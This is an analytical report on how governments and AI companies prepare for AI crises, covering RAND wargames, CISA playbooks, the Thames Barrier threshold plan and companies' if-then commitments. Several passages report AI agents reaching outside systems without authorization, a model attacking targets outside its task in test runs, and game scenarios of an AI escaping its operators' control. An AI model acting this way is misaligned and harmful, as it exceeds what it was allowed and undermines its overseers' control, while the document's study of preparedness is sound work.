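In 2025, RAND ran six sessions of *Cyber Surprise*, a game about a Chinese breakthrough, with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, summarizes RAND's findings.

The players learn from the first intelligence report that China has built an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair flaws in software. The United States has long relied on such flaws to get into Chinese networks. As China begins using LING MAO, it repairs these flaws faster than anyone has before, and the United States starts to lose its access.

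Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Other attacks cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon, threatening the production of computer chips. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

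Many players wanted to act aggressively. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they didn't know how capable the Chinese system was, how it compared with American models, or who had launched the attacks.

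The sessions show that experienced people can find escalation reasonable in this situation, which suggests that an American government might attack China over something China had not done. But the games can't be used to estimate how often a real cabinet would choose to escalate. The designers gave the players an advantage that was disappearing by the day, which would push almost anyone to act quickly. RAND also writes both turns of its games in advance, so players who recommend sabotage in the first turn don't face a Chinese response to it in the second.

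### How many games RAND has run

RAND has published findings on many other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have already reached it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic that begins when somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and then attacks AI facilities.

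RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* deals with mass unemployment and the power of AI companies. RAND also combined the results of five scenarios in one report and did the same for games with a European setting. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) worked with senior officials from three governments for the smallest series, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

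| Games | Number | Dates | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | 50 in total |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 | – |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | Analysts, experts and some former senior officials |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | 119 in total |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Included former officials, law students and RAND staff |
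| Five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | – |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Usually 10 to 16 per game |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | – |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | Published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials per game |

The numbers add up to 105, but some reports probably count the same games. Two reports include Business and Civil Society, two include Cyber Surprise, and the European games may also appear in other reports. The first two scenarios, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare and the set of five must be separate, which makes 53 games, and there was at least one Economic Crisis game. The published total is therefore between 54 and 105.

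RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* claims "hundreds" of simulations, which may include runs that RAND hasn't written up. In 2025 Rich Girven of RAND gave more precise figures of 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players per game, which fits the published method. Because of the overlap, a finding that appears in three reports may come partly from the same group of people.

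### What the players asked for

Players repeatedly found that they knew too little about the companies building AI. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether the American company had really reached AGI before deciding whether to help it. In the European exercises, criminals carried out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had paid for. Officials had no independent way to check how dangerous the model was, so they relied on its developer, which had a reason to play down the problem.

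Players also wanted to know quickly who was responsible for an attack. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected China treated this as an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join a coalition against them, and if an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its cooperation at the same time. A few measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

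Players also lacked playbooks, which are plans that set out who does what in a particular kind of crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the players learned in the second turn that AI agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They knew of no plan for finding the affected machines and shutting them down. In two runs they also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The European officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

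These requests are less independent than they look. RAND tells its notetakers to record key issues, capabilities and playbooks, including any that the discussion only implies. For the economic games, it also used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, which its staff then reviewed. Almost any group that spends two hours on an unfamiliar disaster will wish for a plan, so it isn't surprising that report after report recommends one. The players' reasons are more informative than the number of reports that repeat a request. For example, the Robot Insurgency players explained why a mistake about the attacker would be so damaging, and an official can check that argument without trusting the game.

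### What the games cannot show

RAND chose the players partly for their interest in AI, so officials who dismiss the idea of AGI were probably less likely to come. For Robot Insurgency, it started with offices that dealt with AI policy, added other national security agencies, and then took recommendations from people it had already invited. It sensibly wanted a mix of technical and non-technical people, but only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and one run had only one official among 12 players.

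The designers also chose the crisis that players faced. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they emphasised loss of control over AI because people often describe the possible harm as very large, although it is unclear how it would happen. Players who face a rogue AI will naturally ask for weapons against it, and some discussed electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics. These discussions give a finance ministry no reason to buy such weapons before it repairs the hospital networks.

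The recommendations are opinions, and some seem to depend on what players believed when they arrived. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The game revealed this disagreement but could not settle it. Like the transport experts, players who spend two hours on one story may also shift their judgments to fit it. RAND's method has no comparison group to detect this, and it doesn't track whether players act differently back at work.

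Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view, say their list of capabilities is incomplete, and want many more runs before judging which policies are best. Girven is similarly modest when he gives the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". He is more ambitious when he suggests that the games reveal how decision quality changes as technology speeds up, because showing this would require an agreed standard for a good decision.

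RAND could improve the evidence in later runs of Robot Insurgency, where it may give players some of what earlier groups asked for, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND chose at random which groups received that capability, comparing the groups would show whether it changed their decisions and whether they argued less.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how countries behave towards one another while they develop AGI and bring it into their economies and armed forces. Unlike the Day After games, Tsunami covers the choices that might lead to a crisis. This should make it better for studying rivalry, but its results depend even more on its designers, who must decide how AGI would change economies and armed forces without real examples to draw on.

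In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 runs of another game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. They conclude that races to build AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest on the experience of people who ran the game and on how players behaved in a world designed for it.

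### An American exercise and a Canadian one

The clearest example of an AI exercise leading to a government document began on 13 June 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident in a system that used AI. CISA wanted to learn how companies and officials should share information and work together, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA later held a second exercise.

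CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. In its press release, CISA credited about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises with shaping the playbook. They may well have improved it, but they were not the reason it exists. Friedman (2024), in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, reported the day after the first exercise that CISA already expected to release a playbook by the end of the year. That commitment is probably why this exercise led to a published document, whereas Britain's Exercise Alice left 12 actions that no one was responsible for.

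The playbook counts as action, but of a limited kind. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for companies that voluntarily share information with the agency. The first exercise also concentrated on incidents that endanger an AI system or other systems that depend on it. Two years later, governments faced a different problem, an AI that attacks someone else's computers.

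On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI barely improves. In others, one or more countries or companies control superintelligence, and in the last, nobody does. This range was better than a Day After game offers, because participants had to consider both that AI might stall and that it might run out of control.

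In their 2026 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments start preparing now for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years, and that they prevent anyone from building it until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They note that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organisation. The report's existence shows that the subject had reached officials near the centre of government. To show more, someone would have to connect the workshop to a later cabinet decision, budget or new office. Canadian cabinet papers are confidential, so such a connection could exist without outsiders knowing.

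Members of Congress have played crisis games too. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees played the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 real Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The scenario began in the summer of 2027. Two days after the exercise, two representatives introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI. The timing alone doesn't show that the exercise led to the bill, since one of the sponsors cited a real attack that a company had disclosed the week before.

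### Companies prepare for the political reaction

AI companies also hold crisis exercises. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* notes that Anthropic declined to comment.

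The reported planning is largely about politics. The companies want to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that might pass after a disaster. Like Milton Friedman, they want their ideas ready before the crisis, and they may be better placed to promote them than a small research group that has drafted a treaty. The reported planning provides little evidence about whether hospitals or power companies would recover any faster.

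Several anonymous insiders told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months, so this forecast can be checked by October 2027. They gave no probabilities. Entrepreneur also quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called one widely discussed worst case, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet, "far-fetched".

### What was in place in summer 2026

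Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026. Some months later, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing reached outside systems without authorization, though these incidents were far milder than those in the game. The delay would not have hurt a government that had acted on the players' requests.

The players had wanted independent knowledge of the most powerful models. By July the Trump administration had issued an executive order establishing federal oversight of such models, including checks for national security risks before general release, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. This partly met their request. But the best-known incident involved an unreleased model during a company's internal test, so a check before release would have come too late.

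Identifying the source was also a problem. In the best-known case, the company under attack worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but the public learned whose agent it was only when the developer disclosed it the following week. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that Australia heard from the developer 84 days after another breach. The Robot Insurgency players had mostly imagined investigators analysing an unknown attacker, but in these cases the developer had records of what its agents had done. A duty to check those records and notify victims promptly might have helped more than a new team of analysts.

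The government had CISA's voluntary playbook as a response plan. On 16 October CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents act without instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind and says the approach differs because the AI is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will find weaknesses, to build ways of stopping them quickly, and to hold drills. The TechRadar piece objects that the advice is for companies that train or test agents and leaves out the organisations whose systems the agents enter. Its author sells security services, but he is right that those organisations need a plan too.

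It was also unclear whether the government could order a shutdown, which players in every run of Robot Insurgency had wanted to do. The bill introduced in July would require developers to be able to suspend their most advanced systems. MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says* quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu, who wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. His request suggests that the government did not already have them.

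The games had therefore identified real gaps before the incidents exposed them. There is much less evidence that the games helped close any. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the October guidance to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a NIST workshop in May and the government's experience testing models. Some officials involved may have played a RAND game and been influenced by it, but nobody has documented this.

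The attack itself seems to have had more effect, much as a real outbreak did in South Korea. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme that approves cloud services for government, told suppliers that they had long known this was coming, "but it wasn't quite real". MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November, after responding to numerous attacks in which criminals or spies had used AI agents, CISA was still urging organisations to practise their response plans and decide in advance who is authorised to contain an attack.

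## Preparing by capability and threshold instead of date

A hospital doesn't need to know when a cyberattack will come to decide who may disconnect its network. Planners in other fields have built formal methods on the same idea. Some look for policies that would work in many possible futures, while others agree in advance to act when a measurement reaches an agreed level. These methods reduce the need for an accurate date but don't remove it, because most preparations take time.

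### Plans that hold up in many futures

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked ones. This works badly when experts can't agree on the likelihoods, or when a risk never makes the list. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

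*Robust decision making*, a method that researchers at RAND set out in 2003, starts with the plan instead of the forecast. Analysts simulate how a proposed plan performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise the plan to handle them, and rerun the simulations. When RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California, the agency's plan did badly mainly when the region became drier, imported water ran short and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions.

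Analysts often compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a health ministry can do nothing, train a general team to restore hospital networks, or set up a specialist unit to deal with rogue AI. The invented figures below show the total cost of each choice, including harm it fails to prevent.

| Future | Do nothing | General team | Specialist unit |
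|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Criminals attack hospitals | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| An AI escapes its developer's control | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 25 | 35 |

The general team is best in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 25 worse than the best choice. The ministry can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

Comparing the largest regrets gives an unlikely disaster as much influence as a likely one, so analysts usually reintroduce probabilities at the end. If the ministry puts the chance of a criminal attack at 10 percent, the specialist unit has the lower expected cost only when the chance of an escape is above about 27 percent. Officials who disagree about the exact chance of an escape might still agree that it is below 27 percent.

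The simulations are only as accurate as the model behind them, and running ten thousand of them would not correct a mistake in that model. A water agency can calculate how much a drought will lower its reservoirs, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI crisis would unfold.

### The Thames flood plan

London's flood planners have an advantage because they can measure the hazard. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect the city from rising seas. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, reports that 1.42 million people are behind the defences.

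The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. As the sea rises, more of these tides would come over the walls if the barrier stayed open, so operators have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. The Environment Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. It wants the upstream walls raised before closures reach that limit, so that the barrier can stay open for higher tides.

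London Climate Change Partnership's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists similar limits for storm tides. One concerns the water level at the barrier that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The next stage of work must be complete before that level passes 6.5 metres above the national reference point.

The agency fixed how high the walls must be at each stage and lets only the dates move. It checks conditions in the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved several deadlines:

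| Work | Original deadline | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline in this plan moved mainly because the agency adopted a higher projection of sea level rise, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and a higher starting level for ordinary high tides. People often describe the plan as responding to the observed sea level, but observation alone did not move the dates. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, close to what the original plan had assumed. The new projection is the top of the official British range for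 RCP8.5, so the plan still uses a high-emissions scenario to set its deadlines. If the projection proves too high, a later review can push the dates back before most of the money has been spent.

Waiting also kept the agency from committing too early. In 2012 it favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one further downstream, at Long Reach. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the review found the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer, so the agency kept all of them open. But until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an area where land is in great demand, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

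A threshold is useful only if planners can predict it early enough to finish building before it is reached. The plan ran into this problem in August 2026, when Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives a cost of at least £20 billion. The current schedule allows 30 years between choosing an option in 2040 and having it in operation in 2070. If the work takes that long, a barrier for 2050 to 2060 would have needed a decision between 2020 and 2030.

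Operators closed the barrier because of river flooding as well as rising seas. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) reports 43 closures in the year 2013/14 by 18 February, 38 of them to reduce flooding from the river. Planners who tracked only the sea level would have missed most of the wear from these closures.

The closure count can also improve without London becoming any safer. The agency plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods by 2035, which would keep the count below 50 but increase the flood risk in parts of west London. This may be sensible, since the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that continued heavy use would make the barrier too unreliable for its original job.

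### A pilot for AI crises

There is no measure of how close an AI crisis is, so Mengesha's team started from what a government would need to be able to do in one. Defence and emergency planners call this *capability-based planning*. They write a range of scenarios, list the abilities each would require, and invest in the abilities that matter most across all the scenarios. The American government drew up its national list this way in the 2000s, but 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so the list favoured abilities useful against terrorists.

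To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios by a rule in a pilot published in August 2026. They picked three yes-or-no questions for each of four kinds of crisis (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks). For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each. This forced them to consider cases they might have skipped, such as an accident caused by a widely available AI that acts without human approval. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe, so the set leans towards disasters.

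The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
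- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They also scored each capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and for harm to others. Shutting down a country's data centres, for example, might score high on both.

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A ministry that cares most about ordinary usefulness would follow the no-regret rule, which counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful to others. A ministry that fears the worst case would follow the insurance rule, which counts the scenarios that are at least globally catastrophic and in which the capability is necessary and at least partly effective.

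The pilot's no-regret rule could rank a capability near the top even if it would backfire in some futures, because the rule counts the scenarios where the capability helps but subtracts nothing for those where it does severe harm. The rule also ignores the cost of building the capability. A finance ministry would need to know both the potential harm and the cost before agreeing that a capability is no-regret.

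Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment seems to help a great deal in a smaller number.

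Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This makes sense because health agencies and cybersecurity teams already exist, whereas no agency has practised regaining control of an AI.

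The team compared existential scenarios with catastrophic ones and found that the existential ones required only four more capabilities, all of them ways of containing AI models, their deployment, their computing power or other infrastructure. If this holds up, the list of extra capabilities needed for the worst case would be short enough for a government to estimate its cost.

The team calls these results a demonstration. Its own members, who had designed the method, rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A rater who already believed in coordination could easily rate it as useful everywhere. A full version would need thousands of judgments. The team tried language models as extra raters but wants to check them against experts first. The scenarios also fit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one.

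The team's most practical advice hardly depends on the ratings. The team suggests that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis now and check which companies and allies would take part in a response. Both steps cost little, and officials in the European crisis games lost time because nobody had settled such questions. The team deliberately left out triggers, so governments can't use the method to decide when to pay for anything more expensive.

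### What two forecasters can agree on

A simple calculation can show when an expensive preparation is worth buying and how much the date matters. Suppose an AI crisis would cause a loss of 100, and a preparation would prevent 20 of it. The ministry can get this protection either by paying an outside team 1 a year to stand by or by spending 5 once on backup systems that last 15 years.

The standby team is worth its fee if the chance of a crisis that year is more than 5 percent, since that chance multiplied by 20 must be more than 1. The backup systems are worth buying if the chance of a crisis over their 15-year life is more than 25 percent, since that chance multiplied by 20 must be more than 5.

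Suppose two forecasters each think the yearly chance of the crisis is constant until it happens. Amira's median is four years away. If the yearly chance is *p*, then (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.5, which gives about 16 percent a year. Ben's median is 24 years away, which gives about 3 percent a year and 35 percent over 15 years.

| Preparation | Chance needed | Amira's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
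| Standby team, 1 a year | 5% in the year | 16%: buy | 3%: don't buy |
| Backup systems, 5 once | 25% over 15 years | 93%: buy | 35%: buy |
| Backup systems that take 3 years to build | 25% while they work | 55%: buy | 32%: buy |
| Backup systems that take 10 years to build | 25% while they work | 16%: don't buy | 26%: just worth buying |

Amira's and Ben's median dates are 20 years apart, yet both would buy the backup systems, which are worth their cost to anyone whose median is less than about 36 years away. They would disagree only about the standby team, which is worth its cost if the median is less than about 13 or 14 years away.

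They agree partly because the backup systems cost only a third of a unit per year of protection, compared with one unit for the team. The systems' long life is not an advantage in itself, because the ministry cannot get its money back for them if the danger fades. It can cancel the team in that case, or hire it later if the danger grows.

If a large preparation takes long enough to build, the person most worried about AI could reasonably oppose it while a calmer colleague supports it. If the systems take three years to build, Amira thinks there is a 41 percent chance that the crisis will come before they are ready, but they are still worth buying. If they take ten years, she would turn them down because she thinks they would probably arrive too late, while Ben would narrowly favor buying them.

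The example assumes that the crisis happens at most once, that it does the same damage whenever it comes, and that the preparation works equally well in every version of it. It doesn't discount future losses or compare the spending with other uses of the money. It also treats the chance of AGI as the chance of a crisis. If AGI led to a crisis only half the time, Ben's estimate of the chance of a crisis would fall from 35 percent to about 18 percent, and he would no longer buy the backup systems even if they were ready immediately. The expected harm from AGI can therefore matter as much to the decision as its expected timing.

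### Triggers, broad timelines and resilience

Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials agree on which observations would make them revise their assumptions. If AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had largely automated more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any plan that relies on a long timeline. Different policies need different signals. Security measures should be based on what AI can be shown to do, even before its release, while help for displaced workers can be based on what happens to jobs and wages. The systems for delivering that help would still take years to prepare, so Sarma's team wants governments to build them before the layoffs start.

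The review warns against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Experts argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Xavier (2026) disagrees in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. He wants public bodies to set rules under which certain capabilities or incidents would automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, though he has not tested the proposal.

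Britain's pandemic planning is a reason to worry about triggers that lead only to reassessment, because officials there reassessed often and postponed the work. But an automatic response to a flawed test could shut down useful systems unnecessarily. A reasonable compromise would be to make minor, reversible steps automatic, such as notifying other agencies or calling a meeting within 48 hours, and to leave major ones to a named person who has to explain the decision.

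Sarma's team also considers the popular argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. The team accepts this for security but notes that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any spending. Rules written too early can protect large companies from smaller rivals or hold back useful defences. These harms are hard to see because nobody can count the products that were never built.

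Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that planners should stop choosing between short and long timelines. Experts have disagreed for years, and many are unsure themselves, so Ord thinks planners should spread probability widely. On his reading, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28 percent chance that AI reaches top human level during the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

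Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk neglect work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a five-year project keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He also warns that a plan for 2035 should not assume that the president, the leading companies or the supply of chips from Taiwan will be the same as today.

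One objection is that disagreement among experts is a weak reason to give everyone's view some weight. If one group has better evidence, averaging its forecast with the others makes the result worse, though a minister usually can't tell which group that is. The 80 percent figure also depends on the alternatives being no more valuable when AI comes early. Ord concedes that work done now may be more valuable because so few people are doing it.

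A broad timeline also isn't enough for a government to decide how much to spend, because the decision depends on costs as well as the spread of dates. Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years comes to a little over 4 percent a year, and his median is 2038. If the crisis in the example came with transformative AI, he would buy the backup systems and narrowly decline the standby team.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever the cause. This includes better defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and technical expertise in government.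 They oppose trying to limit powerful models to a few organisations, because they expect such controls to fail and to leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach fits the hospital example well. A recovery team is useful against criminals, software faults and rogue AI, and the ministry can train it without taking a position on superintelligence. They are also right that a capability in a laboratory is not yet a danger outside it. Sarma's team cites their point that practical barriers help determine whether a new ability favours attackers or defenders.

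But attackers don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, so slow adoption in the economy protects less against them than against mass unemployment. Resilience also depends on society surviving the first failure and being able to learn from it. That is possible after most cyberattacks, but it might not be with an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can switch off. In the capability pilot, the worst scenarios required containment, which the ability to recover cannot replace. Resilience and containment can even conflict. Releasing a model openly may help thousands of defenders, but nobody can recall it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this kind of conflict, which a government cannot avoid by calling every measure robust.

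### Two commitments in 2026

AI companies have set thresholds for themselves through *if-then commitments*, promises to take a particular safety measure if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. In principle, these need no forecast, because the company tests each model and acts whenever one shows that ability. Two events in 2026 showed how such promises work under pressure.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The April 2025 version required safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the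 rating on 1 September and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can lead to action. OpenAI tightened its controls while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, as a cautious company should. The evidence would be stronger if the threshold had been the only pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company paused some training for two weeks in August afterwards, so it might have restricted Astra even without a written policy.

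OpenAI also measured the capability, set the standard for its safeguards and decided that it had met that standard. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Astra before release. According to The Next Web, the institute reported on 28 September that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters may well prevent this in the public version. However, the public saw the result more than three weeks after the release began, too late to debate whether OpenAI should wait.

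From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge before a test could force a pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Mengesha and colleagues say any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by its rivals.

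The argument for the change is serious. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the world could end up with more dangerous AI. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and then ignoring it. But the original pledge was supposed to withstand competition. If every company waits to pause until it is well ahead or its rivals have agreed to stop, none will pause in a close race. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of stopping alone, which is a reason for governments to set and enforce the thresholds.

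### Who measures and who acts

| Threshold | Who measures it | Who must act | What can make them act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 closures of the Thames Barrier a year | A public agency, from counts of real closures | The agency and the owners of the river walls | Public funding; in London, a law of 1879 |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | OpenAI, with some outside testing | OpenAI | Its own policy and public pressure |
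| Anthropic's original pause pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own policy, which it rewrote |
| RAND's example of half of AI research automated | Mainly the AI companies, which hold the records | Government planners | Nothing specified |

The Thames plan has the strongest arrangements, though they are incomplete. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's more than 3,000 fixed defences and depends on other owners to maintain the rest. In London, the 1879 law lets the Agency repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside London, it has no express power to force owners to do the work. Nobody can compel a future government to spend £20 billion on a new barrier.

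AI thresholds are weaker because they are harder to measure and verify. A closure of the barrier is hard to dispute, whereas a model's score depends on the test, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try. Companies also set their thresholds at different levels, and Mengesha and colleagues say that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate before sharing figures on how much of their research AI does, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

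California has begun to enforce such promises. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would make it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a pledge, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from rewriting one.

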